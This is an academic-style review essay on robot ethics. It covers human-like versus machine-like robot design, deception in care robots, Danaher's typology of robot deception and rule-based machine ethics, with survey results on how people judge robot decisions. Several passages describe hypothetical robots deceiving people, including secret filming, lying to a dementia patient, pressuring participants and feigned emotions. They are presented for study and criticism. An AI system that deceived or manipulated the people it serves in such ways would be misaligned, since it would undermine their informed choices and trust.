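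Mazzola and colleagues argue that a robot needs social skills and transparency together. A robot that doesn't understand its audience will explain itself in ways that people can't use. A robot with social skills but little transparency can lead people to trust it blindly. Suppose a care robot notices that a patient is frustrated and slows down for her. She may conclude that it would also notice if she were about to fall, even if it wouldn't. They thus concede that the social skills their colleagues want to build are dangerous on their own.

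Mazzola and colleagues recommend that robots combine speech, bodily signals and graphics, and adjust the level of detail to the person. Language models can now explain a robot's behaviour in fluent sentences, but the authors warn that these explanations may be false or may not reflect how the robot decided. They expect bodily signals to reduce the need for speech, because people interpret others through shared ways of moving. This is a position paper without experiments, so it doesn't establish how far such signals correct misplaced trust.

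*Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics* questions whether understanding between humans and robots can be mutual. It argues that each leading account of mutual understanding is either implausibly reductionist or so demanding that robots may be unable to satisfy it. Mazzola and colleagues could drop the word "mutual" and keep most of their proposal, because a robot that predicts a person well and shows her what it will do next is useful even if it doesn't, strictly speaking, understand anything.

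### Compatible with people, but not copies of them

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, offer physical, cognitive, social and ethical design principles for humanoids. They agree that people intuitively predict movements that resemble their own. For example, they want the robot's head to turn separately from its body, so that it can glance at something without turning its torso. They don't require a realistic face.

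Liu and colleagues say, though, that they aim to make humanoids "human compatible", not human-like. People and humanoids differ in their bodies, thinking, vulnerability and accountability, and the researchers warn that pursuing likeness for its own sake risks deception and misplaced trust. They would copy human patterns where people need them for coordination and keep the differences that make the robot safer or easier to understand.

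They illustrate this with a test of Fitts' law on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. An operator guided its arm by hand to point at a 2-centimetre square from distances of 20 to 50 centimetres, and a neural network learned to imitate 99 successful attempts. Fitts' law accounted for 74% of the variation in the operator's movement times and 60% of the variation in the network's simulated movements, but the relationship did not hold on the real robot. Both in simulation and on the real robot, the arm also often reached the square and then circled around it without stopping, so someone waiting to take a cup from its hand wouldn't know when to reach for it.

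The network received no feedback from the robot's sensors during these movements, which made failure more likely, and Liu and colleagues used only one robot and one operator. The test showed that the robot's timing differed from a human's, which a count of successes could have missed. But it had no onlookers, so it can't show how much that difference would confuse people.

### People are hard to predict too

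An obvious objection is that people are a poor model of predictability. Mazzola and colleagues acknowledge that people act on hidden intentions, misread situations and respond to events that others don't know about. Even in Huber's simple task, a human partner was easy to read only when he did what was expected. When a trained partner delivered the cubes 20 centimetres to one side of the natural position, the average delay rose from 0.23 to 0.53 seconds. That was slightly longer than the 0.47 seconds for a humanoid robot that moved smoothly to the natural position.

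Supporters can reply that the objection confuses two timescales. Most people can tell where a stranger's hand will be in half a second, even though nobody can say what she will do this afternoon. A robot could copy the way she moves without copying her moods or changes of mind. This answers the objection well for movement, but it makes a human-like mind less attractive, because the mind is the source of those moods and changes. Sandini and colleagues themselves describe human nature as contradictory and continually changing.

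### Bodies that can do other things

A robot may have wheels, a wrist that turns all the way round, or cameras on every side. With those cameras, it doesn't need to turn its head towards a cup before picking it up. Making it do so takes time and helps only the onlooker. Smooth movement can also be slower than movement with a trapezoidal velocity profile, which lets an industrial robot use its full acceleration. Supporters of human-like movement can accept these delays for the sake of communication, and a glance at the cup isn't deceptive if the robot then reaches for it.

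The greater difficulty is that people may assume a robot is more human-like than it is. If a robot's arm usually moves like a person's, someone working beside it will expect its elbow to bend like a person's. If the elbow can also bend backwards, she won't expect that movement and may be standing in the way. A designer could forbid such movements near people and allow them when the robot is alone. Liu and colleagues suggest a related rule: as the risk rises, a robot should move more slowly and less stiffly and make its intentions more obvious.

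Some machines can copy little of how humans move. A drone, for example, has no hand to slow down in a curve and no eyes to turn towards its goal. Its designer could copy the smooth acceleration of human movement but would have to invent most of the other signals.

### Signals that people can learn

Pedestrians and drivers understand car indicator lights, even though the human body has nothing like them. Drivers can use an indicator to signal a turn before the car begins to turn, which they can't do through the car's movement alone. If people learn such signals easily, robots could communicate with lights and sounds instead of human-like movement, and move in whatever way works best.

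Even infants learn to anticipate machines. *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* reports that from about seven months, infants look ahead to the object that a human hand is about to grasp, and that they do the same for a mechanical claw a few months later. The delay suggests that human hands are easier to read, as Sciutti and colleagues would expect, but it is short. Sciutti and colleagues also count waving and pointing as human signals, and trace them to human culture. People therefore have to learn at least some human signals too, and human-like signals are easier to understand partly because people already know them.

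That advantage matters at a first meeting, when the danger may be greatest. Huber's participants reacted faster with practice when a human partner kept delivering cubes to the same place, even an odd one, but on average they did not improve with the robots. However, they received only six cubes in each condition, too few to predict how someone would do after months of working with a robot.

Indicator lights also work because cars use them in much the same way. Liu and colleagues expect people to meet humanoids from many manufacturers, running different AI models, and people can't learn a new colour code for each one. This is a good argument against each manufacturer having its own code, but a common standard would solve the problem as well as human-like movement would. A robot can also use both lights and human-like movement. Liu and colleagues count lights, sounds and body direction among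 a humanoid's means of expression, and a light could signal that the robot is about to set off while its movement shows where it is going.

### What a human-like mind would add

Huber's industrial arm used a formula to produce its smooth movements, and people still understood them sooner than the trapezoidal ones. Neither that experiment nor the weight-judging one required the robot to think like a person. The case for giving robots a human-like mind has to come from longer tasks, in which a robot makes mistakes and somebody has to work out why.

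Sandini and colleagues argue that people would understand a robot's mistakes better if it had learned as they did, by acting and seeing what followed. They contrast this with robot arms that learn from large sets of demonstrations, which can perform well in a familiar setting but fail when someone changes the tablecloth or moves an object slightly. A person would find that failure baffling and hardly know what to correct. They think a robot that had learned through its own actions should generalise better and make better use of a person's corrections.

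Sandini and colleagues compare this kind of teaching to training a dog, which succeeds despite poor communication because the dog learns through its body and from the situation. The comparison supports learning by doing, but it weakens their demand for a human-like mind, because people learn to read and correct dogs, whose minds are very different from human minds. A fair test would compare two robots that moved identically and differed only in how they reasoned, but nobody can run it until the kind of robot Sandini and colleagues want exists.

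## The view that robots should be plainly machines

When a robot smiles or nods, people may think it has matching feelings. In September 2010 the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities held a retreat on robotics, where people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences drafted five rules for those who design, sell and use robots. The rules appeared online in 2011, and *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) republished them with only minor corrections.

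The fourth rule calls robots "manufactured artefacts" that "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users". It also requires their machine nature to be "transparent".

Boden and colleagues worried that when someone who can't keep a pet grows fond of a robot toy, the manufacturer might exploit this by claiming that the toy has needs or desires that cost money to satisfy. The rule still lets a robot give an impression of real intelligence, which they thought was sometimes desirable, as long as anyone who owns or deals with the robot can find out what it is. They compared finding out to lifting the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*, and wondered whether robots should carry a bar code or have an entry in a register.

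They found this rule the hardest to word, and the wording leaves gaps. A company could say that it deceives customers to comfort them, not to exploit them. A bar code might technically satisfy the rule, but it would do little to help a person with dementia who thinks the robot is a cat.

### Why it matters that people see a machine

The research council worried that the public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Bryson (2016), one of the drafters, reports in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the academics themselves raised the issue of deception. They agreed that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots, together with people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines. Bryson thinks the resulting confusion lets companies and governments manipulate people, for example by making a robot seem responsible for the harm it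 does.

A householder who finds a car embedded in her front wall can trace the owner through the number plate, and she doesn't hold the car responsible. Bryson wants her to be able to do the same with a robot. Two of the other rules are meant to help: humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. But if the robot had a face and apologised, she might direct some of her anger at it, which would benefit its manufacturer.

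Bryson also argues that because robots are property and owning persons is wrong, nobody should build a robot that is a person. This objection to human-like robots doesn't depend on deception, so it would apply even to a robot whose feelings were real.

People who forget what a robot is may also misjudge what it will do. In another of Bryson's cases, a family comes to think of its household robot as a pet or a trusted relative. They forget how easily it can pass on what it sees and hears, and private conversations may end up in a cloud service that hackers can break into. They would be more careful if they thought of the robot as a device with a microphone.

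Wortham, in *What's that robot thinking?*, makes a similar argument about behaviour in general. People try to understand complicated things by imagining what those things are thinking, and this misleads them about robots. People who watched a film of a simple robot wandering round a room offered various mistaken theories about its purpose, but other viewers understood it better when they were shown a display of its decisions. Wortham would like robots to show or tell people what they are doing, using explanations that come directly from their control software.

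He adds that people wouldn't need to trust such robots because they would always know what the robots were doing. That goes too far, because a nurse can't study a display while lifting a patient, and a display of the robot's current decision may not show what the robot would do if the patient slipped.

Knowing only that a robot is a machine also does little to help people predict what it will do. A person who expects a robot to behave like a human at least has detailed expectations, even if some are wrong. If she gives them up, she needs others, and most people know little about how robots work. The argument that people predict a robot better when they see it as a machine therefore depends on giving them explanations like those Wortham proposes.

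### Deception in care

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), by the computer scientists and legal scholars Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, summarises Robert and Linda Sparrow's argument that a comforting illusion may wrong a person even if she never complains. Older people want somebody to care about them. A robot can't do that, so it can make them feel cared for only by giving them a false belief. The Sparrows object to this because they hold that people have a duty to perceive the world accurately.

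Berzuk and colleagues report that Noel and Amanda Sharkey think engaging with robotic babies or animals as though they were alive would infringe older people's dignity. In later work, the Sharkeys judge deception mainly by the harm it does, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. For example, a woman's family may visit less often because they think her robot keeps her company, or she may confide in it without realising who else will learn her secrets.

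If harm is what matters, the benefits count too. Wortham says years of study have shown that companion robots improve long-term quality of life for people with dementia. Some roboticists object to the fourth rule because they think a robot can relieve loneliness only by deceiving people. Bryson replies that this should be tested by experiment. People become deeply attached to characters in novels and to objects that plainly have no thoughts, so a robot may not need to deceive anyone to be good company. If experiments showed that it did, the harms and benefits of deception would be open to debate.

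A trial could give two groups the same robot pet and regularly remind one group that it was a machine. If loneliness fell equally in both groups, the deception would be unnecessary. The trial would be hardest to run with people who forget the reminders, who are the people the Sharkeys worry about most.

Another defence of care robots compares them to nurses. Berzuk and colleagues attribute it to Meacham and Studley, who point out that patients want a nurse to behave well and don't insist that his feelings match his manner. This answers the Sparrows well when the patient wants competent help, but less well when she wants a friend.

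Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions that machines create to stage magic. An audience can enjoy a trick without believing in it. The Sharkeys accept this for people who know something about robots, but small children and people with cognitive impairments may not realise that there is a trick.

Some professional caregivers object to robots imitating a particular person. *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* reports that caregivers called a suggestion that the humanoid robot Pepper might speak in the voice of a user's loved one fake and deceptive. Participants said that Pepper should not imitate family members.

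### Why telling people may not be enough

A manufacturer could try to answer these objections by telling everyone that its robot is a machine. Berzuk and colleagues doubt that this would work. They start from *informed consent*, the standard in medicine and research that a person must understand what she is agreeing to, not just be told about it. A patient who consents to a "tissue removal", for instance, may not realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ.

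People can know that a social robot is a machine and still respond to its face and voice as they would to a person's. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* calls this *partial deception*. It resembles suspending disbelief at the theatre, except that it isn't always willing, because people are often unaware of the effect the machine has on them.

Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot gave people menial tasks. The participants could stop at any time, but when they tried to, the robot urged them to continue. Nearly half obeyed, although many thought the robot was broken or mistaken. This supports the claim that knowledge doesn't cancel social pressure. However, some participants said they obeyed because they believed robots couldn't respond to anything new, so presumably they saw no point in arguing. They gave in partly because they regarded the robot as a machine, which counts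 against the view that seeing a machine as a machine protects people.

Berzuk and colleagues conclude that the burden shouldn't fall on users alone. They compare robot makers to bars. A bar profits when its customers drink, and drinking makes them less able to look after themselves, so the law gives the bar a duty to keep them safe. They argue that a company using a friendly robot to lower people's guard should likewise have obligations that match the risk it creates.

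They ask designers to narrow the gap between what a robot appears able to do and what it can do, and to leave people free to decide whether to interact with it. They accept that every social robot will create some false impressions, but designers may be able to limit these to matters that would have little effect on whether a person agrees to interact. The paper is theoretical and includes no test of how well this would work.

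### The pause before the plate

One of Berzuk and colleagues' examples is a restaurant robot that makes a hesitation gesture when it clears plates, to give people time to react. If its hand stops for a second just short of a diner's plate, she can correctly infer that it is about to take the plate, and she has time to object.

But people often hesitate because they are unsure, so she may also infer that the robot doubts whether she has finished. She would be wrong if its programmers had added a one-second pause before every plate.

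The mistake matters if she relies on it. A human waiter who was unsure would notice if she shook her head, but if the robot checks only whether her hand is on the plate, it will take her dinner anyway. The pause makes the robot's next move easier to predict, but it gives her a false idea of how the robot will respond to her.

The programmers could solve this by making the robot do what the gesture implies. The robot could estimate whether she has finished, and leave the plate if she objects by word or gesture. She would then be right to think that she could change what it does, whether or not it felt anything like doubt. Or they could replace the robot's gesture with a light, which doesn't suggest hesitation, although she would have to learn what it meant.

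### Three kinds of deception

Whether the pause counts as deception depends on the definition. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher says that a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of that signal, and this serves an ulterior end, the robot's own or somebody else's. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the deception is about.

- *External state deception* is about the outside world, as when a medical robot misleads a patient about her health to tempt her into unnecessary treatment.
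- *Superficial state deception* is about an ability or inner state that the robot lacks, as when it seems to look at someone but can't see.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals an ability or inner state that the robot has, as when it turns its eyes away but keeps recording with a concealed camera.

External state deception doesn't need human-like signals, since a printed report could mislead the patient just as well. Most of the worry about such signals concerns superficial states, because a smile suggests friendliness and a steady gaze suggests attention. But human-like signals can also help hide an ability. For example, averted eyes disguise a camera well because people assume a robot sees with its eyes.

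The pause before the plate suggests doubt, a superficial state. But if the pause is meant only to give the diner time, it arguably lacks the ulterior end that Danaher's definition requires. It would have one if the restaurant used the pause to make customers feel looked after so that they spent more.

Danaher doesn't think that superficial states usually involve deception. People can't look directly into each other's minds, so they have to judge each other's feelings by behaviour. He thinks they should judge robots the same way, a position he calls *ethical behaviourism*. If a robot behaves in every respect as though it cares about someone, she is entitled to treat its care as genuine. Painted eyes aren't enough evidence that a robot can see, because a robot that could see would also do things like follow her round the room with its gaze or describe her clothes. Danaher is much more worried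 about hidden states, and regards deception about them as a form of betrayal.

Musiał (2023) objects in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* that Danaher's approach gives no way to determine whether a robot has deceived someone about a superficial state. Danaher can reply that inconsistent behaviour would expose the deception. But discovering inconsistencies takes time, and a pedestrian may have only a second to decide whether a delivery robot with painted eyes has noticed her.

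Her case also shows why overestimating a robot can be dangerous. The pedestrian who thinks the robot has seen her will step out in front of it. Berzuk and colleagues argue that people who overestimate a robot may trust it too much, whereas they read Danaher's theory as implying that such people will at worst be too cautious.

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people each to judge one of three stories. Each story illustrated one of Danaher's kinds of deception. In one, a robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a holiday rental. In the third, a robot shop worker that has no feelings complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, and a concerned colleague tells it to stop.

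Participants rated the secret filming as the most deceptive and approved of it least, which fits Danaher's view of hidden states. They rated the lie about the husband and the complaint of soreness as similarly deceptive. But they generally approved of the lie and not the complaint, so they were less tolerant of superficial state deception than Danaher is.

It's hard to tell what people were reacting to because there was only one story for each kind of deception. The lie spared a sick woman distress, while the complaint left a colleague to find someone else to help with the couch. The filming would have invaded privacy even without a human-like signal to conceal it, and the story mentions no such signal. Participants who read about the filming often thought that someone other than the robot was involved in the deception. They were still aware of the humans behind it, but a cleaning robot in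 a written story has little of the charisma that worries Bryson.

### If people will see a mind anyway

Supporters of human-like design can reply that people will anthropomorphise robots whatever designers do. Wortham himself notes that people talk of cars that don't want to start and toasters that like burning toast. Berzuk and colleagues cite research, going back to a 1944 study by Heider and Simmel, in which people attributed intentions and emotions to moving abstract shapes and even to a moving stick. If people do this with a stick, designers can't prevent it by making robots plain, so they might as well direct the habit towards signals that help people predict what a robot will do. Kate Darling makes a related argument that the law should take account of the public's tendency to anthropomorphise robots.

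Critics can accept that people will inevitably anthropomorphize machines and still object to how designers exploit this habit. Remmers (2019), in *The Ethical Significance of Human Likeness in Robotics and AI*, argues that the important ethical questions arise when designers deliberately use anthropomorphism to shape how people relate to machines, not from whether machines could have minds. A driver who says her car hates cold mornings doesn't expect it to care about her. But Bryson worries about an owner who hires a house sitter so that her robot won't be lonely, and a manufacturer can make that more likely by having the robot say it misses her.

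The studies of shapes and sticks show that people see intentions even in things without faces. Adding a face could still make a difference, so the studies don't show that the choice of design is unimportant.

The reply does show that leaving off the face isn't enough. Viewers misread Wortham's simple robot even though nobody had designed it to mislead them, so even a plain robot needs some way to explain its behaviour. Critics also have no reason to oppose every human-like feature. Smooth hand movements, for instance, don't suggest that a robot has feelings. Wincing when somebody bumped into it would suggest that it was in pain, but the robot could beep instead.

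## The view that the best action comes first

If a robot should be plainly a machine, perhaps it doesn't need to choose as a person would. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, argue that most people are far from ideal moral agents. They want machines that work out the right action from ethical principles and then take it.

Supporters of this view think a machine could avoid several human weaknesses. People favour themselves and those close to them. They estimate the consequences of an action rather than calculating them, and they overlook alternatives. Emotion can also lead them to abandon principles they accept. Engineers could build a machine to be impartial and to consider its options more thoroughly.

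Critics object that a machine without feelings can't appreciate anyone else's. Anderson and Anderson reply that engineers might train it to take suffering into account without making it suffer. They also distinguish doing the right thing from being responsible for it. Responsibility may require free will and intentions, but a robot nurse could give the right dose and cite the right reason for it without having either.

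Anderson and Anderson use "best" to mean morally best. A robot has more reason to act against people's expectations when doing so is morally better than when it only saves the robot time or energy. For example, a robot has a good excuse for startling a patient if it is trying to reach someone who has stopped breathing, but not if it is only saving four seconds, which does nothing for the patient.

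### Two residents and one remote control

*Robot Be Good*, a *Scientific American* article in which Anderson and Anderson present their work to general readers, describes an imagined dispute between two residents of an assisted-living facility. The man asks the robot for the television remote so that he can watch *The View*, but the woman wants to watch *The Price Is Right*. The robot gives the remote to the woman and explains to the man that this is fair because he saw his favourite show the day before.

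A robot that simply maximised pleasure might decide differently. *Hedonistic act utilitarianism* holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure after subtracting displeasure. Anderson and Anderson turn this into a calculation over everyone the action affects:

$$\text{total net pleasure} = \sum_i \left(\text{intensity}_i \times \text{duration}_i \times \text{probability}_i\right).$$

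Intensity might run from −2 for strong displeasure to 2 for strong pleasure. Suppose the man loves his show (2) and would hate to miss it (−2), while the woman mildly likes hers (1) and would mildly mind missing it (−1). Both shows last an hour and the reactions are certain, so duration and probability are both 1. Giving him the remote scores 2 − 1 = 1, and giving it to her scores 1 − 2 = −1. The robot therefore gives it to him, and will do the same every morning, because the sum doesn't include who had the remote yesterday.

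Anderson and Anderson take this kind of criticism seriously. The sum counts only future effects, so it leaves out what people deserve, which depends on the past. A defender of the sum could include the woman's growing resentment, but the robot would then favour whichever resident resented losing more, and a good-natured woman might never see her programme. Taking turns avoids this. It would also protect the unpopular resident whom a robot trained on approval learned to serve last, because complaints don't change whose turn it is.

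Care workers could follow the same rule, but a tired one may give in to whoever complains loudest or favour a resident she likes. A robot has no preference among residents unless someone gives it one.

### Learning a principle from cases

Explicit rules can make a robot predictable even if the rules are bad. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics tell a robot to obey people unless that would harm a human, and to put its own safety last. In one of his stories, bullies order a robot to dismantle itself. It has to obey, as anyone who knew the laws could have predicted.

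Anderson and Anderson prefer *prima facie duties*, which a robot should normally fulfil but may override when another duty matters more. They tested the idea on a common medical dilemma in which a competent adult refuses a treatment, and a health worker has to either accept his decision or try again to change his mind. The relevant duties are to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy.

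Each option gets a profile, a list of numbers recording how far it satisfies or violates each duty. The researchers collected cases on which they assumed medical ethicists agreed, then used a program that learns logical rules from examples to extract a principle from them. In the Scientific American version, a robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

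They put this principle into a Nao, the small humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield also used. A doctor tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could do, how much benefit it offers, and how soon the harm could occur or the benefit would be lost. The robot reminds the patient when the possible harm or loss of benefit outweighs his autonomy. It emails the doctor only once the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. If he refuses a vitamin pill, the robot should leave him alone, but if he refuses his heart medicine, it will remind him again and eventually email the doctor.

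The principle still comes from human judgment, as manners learned from smiles and frowns would, but it draws on experts' considered verdicts rather than the reactions of whoever is in the room. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed nearly the opposite in 2005. Their robot would search the web for what people generally find acceptable, because they thought imitating millions of people might be safer than imitating a few ethicists. Anderson and Anderson suspect that users will demand better-than-average conduct from a robot.

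The doctor's figures can also bring back the partiality that the robot was supposed to remove. If she takes some patients' pain less seriously than others', she will enter lower figures for harm to them, and the robot will act on those figures.

Anderson and Anderson think that machines shouldn't make autonomous decisions on questions where ethicists disagree. This can work for medication, because the robot can ask the doctor. A car about to crash can't consult anyone in time, so someone has to decide beforehand what it will do.

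### Principles that people can check

Designers can make a machine behave well by ruling out bad options, without giving it any ethical principles. The philosopher James Moor calls such a machine an *implicit ethical agent*. An *explicit ethical agent*, in his terms, uses ethical principles to work out what to do. Anderson and Anderson want the explicit kind because it can justify its choices and has principles to guide it in situations nobody foresaw.

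In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino argue that people can trust autonomous robots only if they know which ethical principles the robots apply, and if the robots apply them deterministically and predictably. As a bad example, they give Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter followers, some of whom got it to make racist remarks. They also mention AlphaGo, a program that beat a world champion at the board game Go with moves that even its developers found hard to explain.

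Determinism is probably less important than they suggest. A trained neural network can always give the same output for the same input, yet nobody may be able to predict that output. The advantage of a rule like taking turns is that a person can apply it in her head.

Explicit principles may also let engineers prove that a robot will follow them. Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello, whose work Anderson and Anderson describe, use *deontic logic*, a formal language for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. They want machine-checked proofs that a robot takes only permitted actions and takes every obligatory one, except in cases of ties or conflicts. They leave the choice of ethical code to others.

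For a small system, an engineer could check every case. Suppose a robot has three duties, and an action can satisfy or violate each duty to one of five degrees. There are then 5³ = 125 possible profiles for an action, and 125² = 15,625 possible pairs for a choice between two actions. The engineer can use a computer to check every pair and find out whether the robot would ever let a patient come to serious harm to avoid bothering him, whereas a trial with real patients would cover only the cases that came up.

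But the proof applies only after someone or something has turned the situation into numbers. If the robot mistakes an unconscious patient for a sleeping one, it can follow its principle perfectly and still leave him to die. Anderson and Anderson also report doubts about whether these logics are practical and efficient enough for real systems.

Short, readable principles are also easy to tamper with. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield says he used to think the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. In his experiment with Vanderelst, a tiny change to the code made a helpful robot aggressive, which helped change his mind. He now seriously doubts that engineers should build ethical decision-making into driverless cars. An owner or technician might choose the wrong ethics settings, or hackers might reverse the settings of a whole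 fleet.

Hackers can attack any driverless car, but Winfield thinks it is far harder to turn one into a weapon if its behaviour doesn't depend on a few ethical rules. This may overstate the difference, because any car that can detect pedestrians to avoid them already has much of what a hacker would need to aim it at them.

### The engineer and the bystander

Alaieri and Vellino imagine a robot that faces a complicated dilemma, calculates the consequences correctly and takes the best option. Someone who can't do the calculation might conclude that the robot acted unethically. Alaieri and Vellino want the robot to explain its decision, and they expect this to be easier for a robot that follows rules than for one that relies on a neural network.

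An explanation afterwards comes too late for anyone who had to react to what the robot did. An engineer can predict a robot's choice from its specification because she knows the robot's principles and can look up its inputs, but a bystander has to predict it at a glance from what he can see and already knows about the robot.

A robot can be predictable in one of these ways but not the other. Scientific American describes an imaginary care robot called EthEl that goes round the residents offering to fetch drinks and carry messages. When a distressed resident asks for a nurse, the duty to prevent harm overrides the duty to do good, and EthEl goes to find one. An engineer could have predicted this exactly. But suppose EthEl was bringing water to a man across the room who didn't hear the request. He sees the robot stop, turn round and leave with his water, and he doesn't know whether it is coming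 back.

A robot can also be predictable without being understandable. If a cleaning robot goes down the same corridor every morning, the staff will know where to expect it, even if nobody can analyse the neural network that controls it. They may be wrong only when something unusual happens, which is when an engineer's specification would have been useful.

A proof that EthEl always puts distress before thirst is useful to the engineer who has to approve EthEl, but it doesn't help the man unless somebody tells him the rule. He could easily learn that rule, but a principle that weighed several duties against each other and changed its answer over time would be much harder for him to learn, even if it produced better decisions.

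Alaieri and Vellino propose a compromise in which fixed rules prevent catastrophic failures and the robot learns and calculates within those limits. Bystanders could then know a few things the robot will never do, though they might still have to guess what it will do next.

### Which choice people expect from a robot

Several experiments suggest that people don't expect the same choices from robots as from humans, so giving a robot human morals may not spare bystanders surprises.

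In 2015, Malle and colleagues asked people about a version of the *trolley problem* in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save four or do nothing and let the four die. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants found the sacrifice more permissible for a robot than for a human, and far fewer thought it morally wrong when a robot made it. They blamed a human considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but they blamed a robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting. The contrast was sharper in three later studies by Malle and Scheutz, reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, where people blamed robots more for doing nothing and humans more for making the sacrifice.

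But the same review reports that Komatsu and colleagues found no difference in how people judged humans and robots, whichever choice the human or robot made.

One explanation is that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes how researchers drew this conclusion from more than 80 randomised experiments. Being judged this way would suit a utilitarian robot, but the explanation doesn't fit every case.

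*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, about a rescue in which, unlike in the trolley problem, the rescuer had to act. Participants judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, the two culprits in the sea-rescue version were drunk, and people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard but disapproved when the robot saved the culprits.

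People therefore judged the robot more strictly than the lifeguard, and they wanted it to choose an outcome that saved fewer lives. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but object when a machine makes the same decision for the same reasons and with the same result. However, they accept it when either a human or a robot nurse disobeys an order that might violate a patient's autonomy.

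Research on end-of-life care published in 2025 also found that people sometimes judge an AI's decision more harshly than a doctor's. This depended on how automated the decision was and on the patient's autonomy. Part of the gap came from a belief that the AI was incompetent or couldn't explain its decisions well, which designers may be able to address.

A robot might therefore still surprise people even if it always chose as a good person would, or always saved the greater number. Expectations may also change with experience. Arnold and Scheutz complain that much research on people's reactions to robots covers only short, one-on-one encounters. Someone who had worked with a rescue robot for a year might know which swimmer it would save first and have come to accept the reason.

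### Whether people want robots to choose at all

People may expect a robot to pull the lever and still prefer that somebody else controlled the lever. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies with online participants, mostly from the United States and Canada. In most of them, each participant read about either a human or a machine and rated how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make the decision, from 1 (least acceptable) to 5 (most acceptable).

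| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Participants were less willing to accept the machine than the doctor, even when the machine's decision saved the child from paralysis. The machine that chose successful surgery scored about the same as the doctor whose patient died. This comparison is rough because the results come from separate studies, and the story with the fatal surgery stressed the doctor's compassion and the machine's lack of it.

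Part of the reason was that participants thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. Bigman and Gray tested whether seeming to have feelings would make a machine more acceptable, using a medical computer that spoke in an expressive voice and said it could experience emotions. Participants rated its capacity for feeling at 1.95, compared with 1.14 for a flat-voiced version, but did not find it significantly more acceptable as a decision-maker. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unnerved people.

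Better performance had more effect, but only when people could compare a doctor with a computer. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer to decide about the surgery, compared with 72% when the computer's rate was 95%. But when each participant rated only one decision-maker, a 95% success rate made no significant difference, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75%.

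Most people were also happy for a machine to advise. Of 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor to decide without it, and only 4 wanted the computer to decide.

These results give Anderson and Anderson's view some support, since many people will let a machine decide if they can see that it decides better. But it is easier to measure how often surgery succeeds than how often a robot is right about whose turn it is to have the remote. All the stories involved life-and-death decisions or parole. Bigman and Gray didn't compare these with non-moral decisions, so their participants may dislike machines making any important decision, not only moral ones.

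### Pills and a board game

A home robot will more often face small moral questions, such as whether to deceive someone frustrated with her own mistakes. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 lay people and 22 ethics experts about two such situations. In one, deception might keep an older adult engaged in learning to sort pills. In the other, a child is playing the board game Connect Four, and an adult or robot could cheer the child up by losing on purpose or letting them cheat.

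Lay people gave their own opinions. The researchers asked the experts to apply five ethical theories, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care, and let them answer "uncertain". They then tested whether people who answered differently for the two tasks were more likely to allow deception in one than in the other.

When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, lay people were significantly less willing to allow deception over the pills than over the games. The experts' answers showed the same pattern under every theory except social justice theory. When the adult and the child had each made only one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care.

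This doesn't establish that lay people and experts agree, because Chen and colleagues compared the two tasks within each group, not the groups with each other. There were few experts, and the analysis excluded their "uncertain" answers (22% on the pills and 38% on the game), so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The situations also differed in two ways at once, since the pills were dangerous and involved an older adult, while the game was harmless and involved a child.

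Still, a rule that a robot must never deceive anyone is stricter than many of these answers. Its advantage is that it makes the robot easy to predict. A child who finds out that the robot sometimes loses on purpose won't know whether she has really won.

### When a good choice takes people by surprise

None of these surveys can show what a robot ought to do. Anderson and Anderson point out that if a majority's approval made an action right, nobody could criticise slavery in a society where most people approved of it. If a machine's decisions about surgery save more patients than a doctor's, other people's discomfort is a poor reason to let those extra patients die.

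But surprising people can also harm them. Scheutz (2017), in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, agrees that robots need moral principles, and also argues that robots in human settings have to meet people's normative expectations because they may otherwise cause harm. For example, when EthEl leaves with the glass, the man waiting for his water may get up to follow the robot, and fall. The robot was right to put a distressed resident before a thirsty one, but its calculation left out how he would react.

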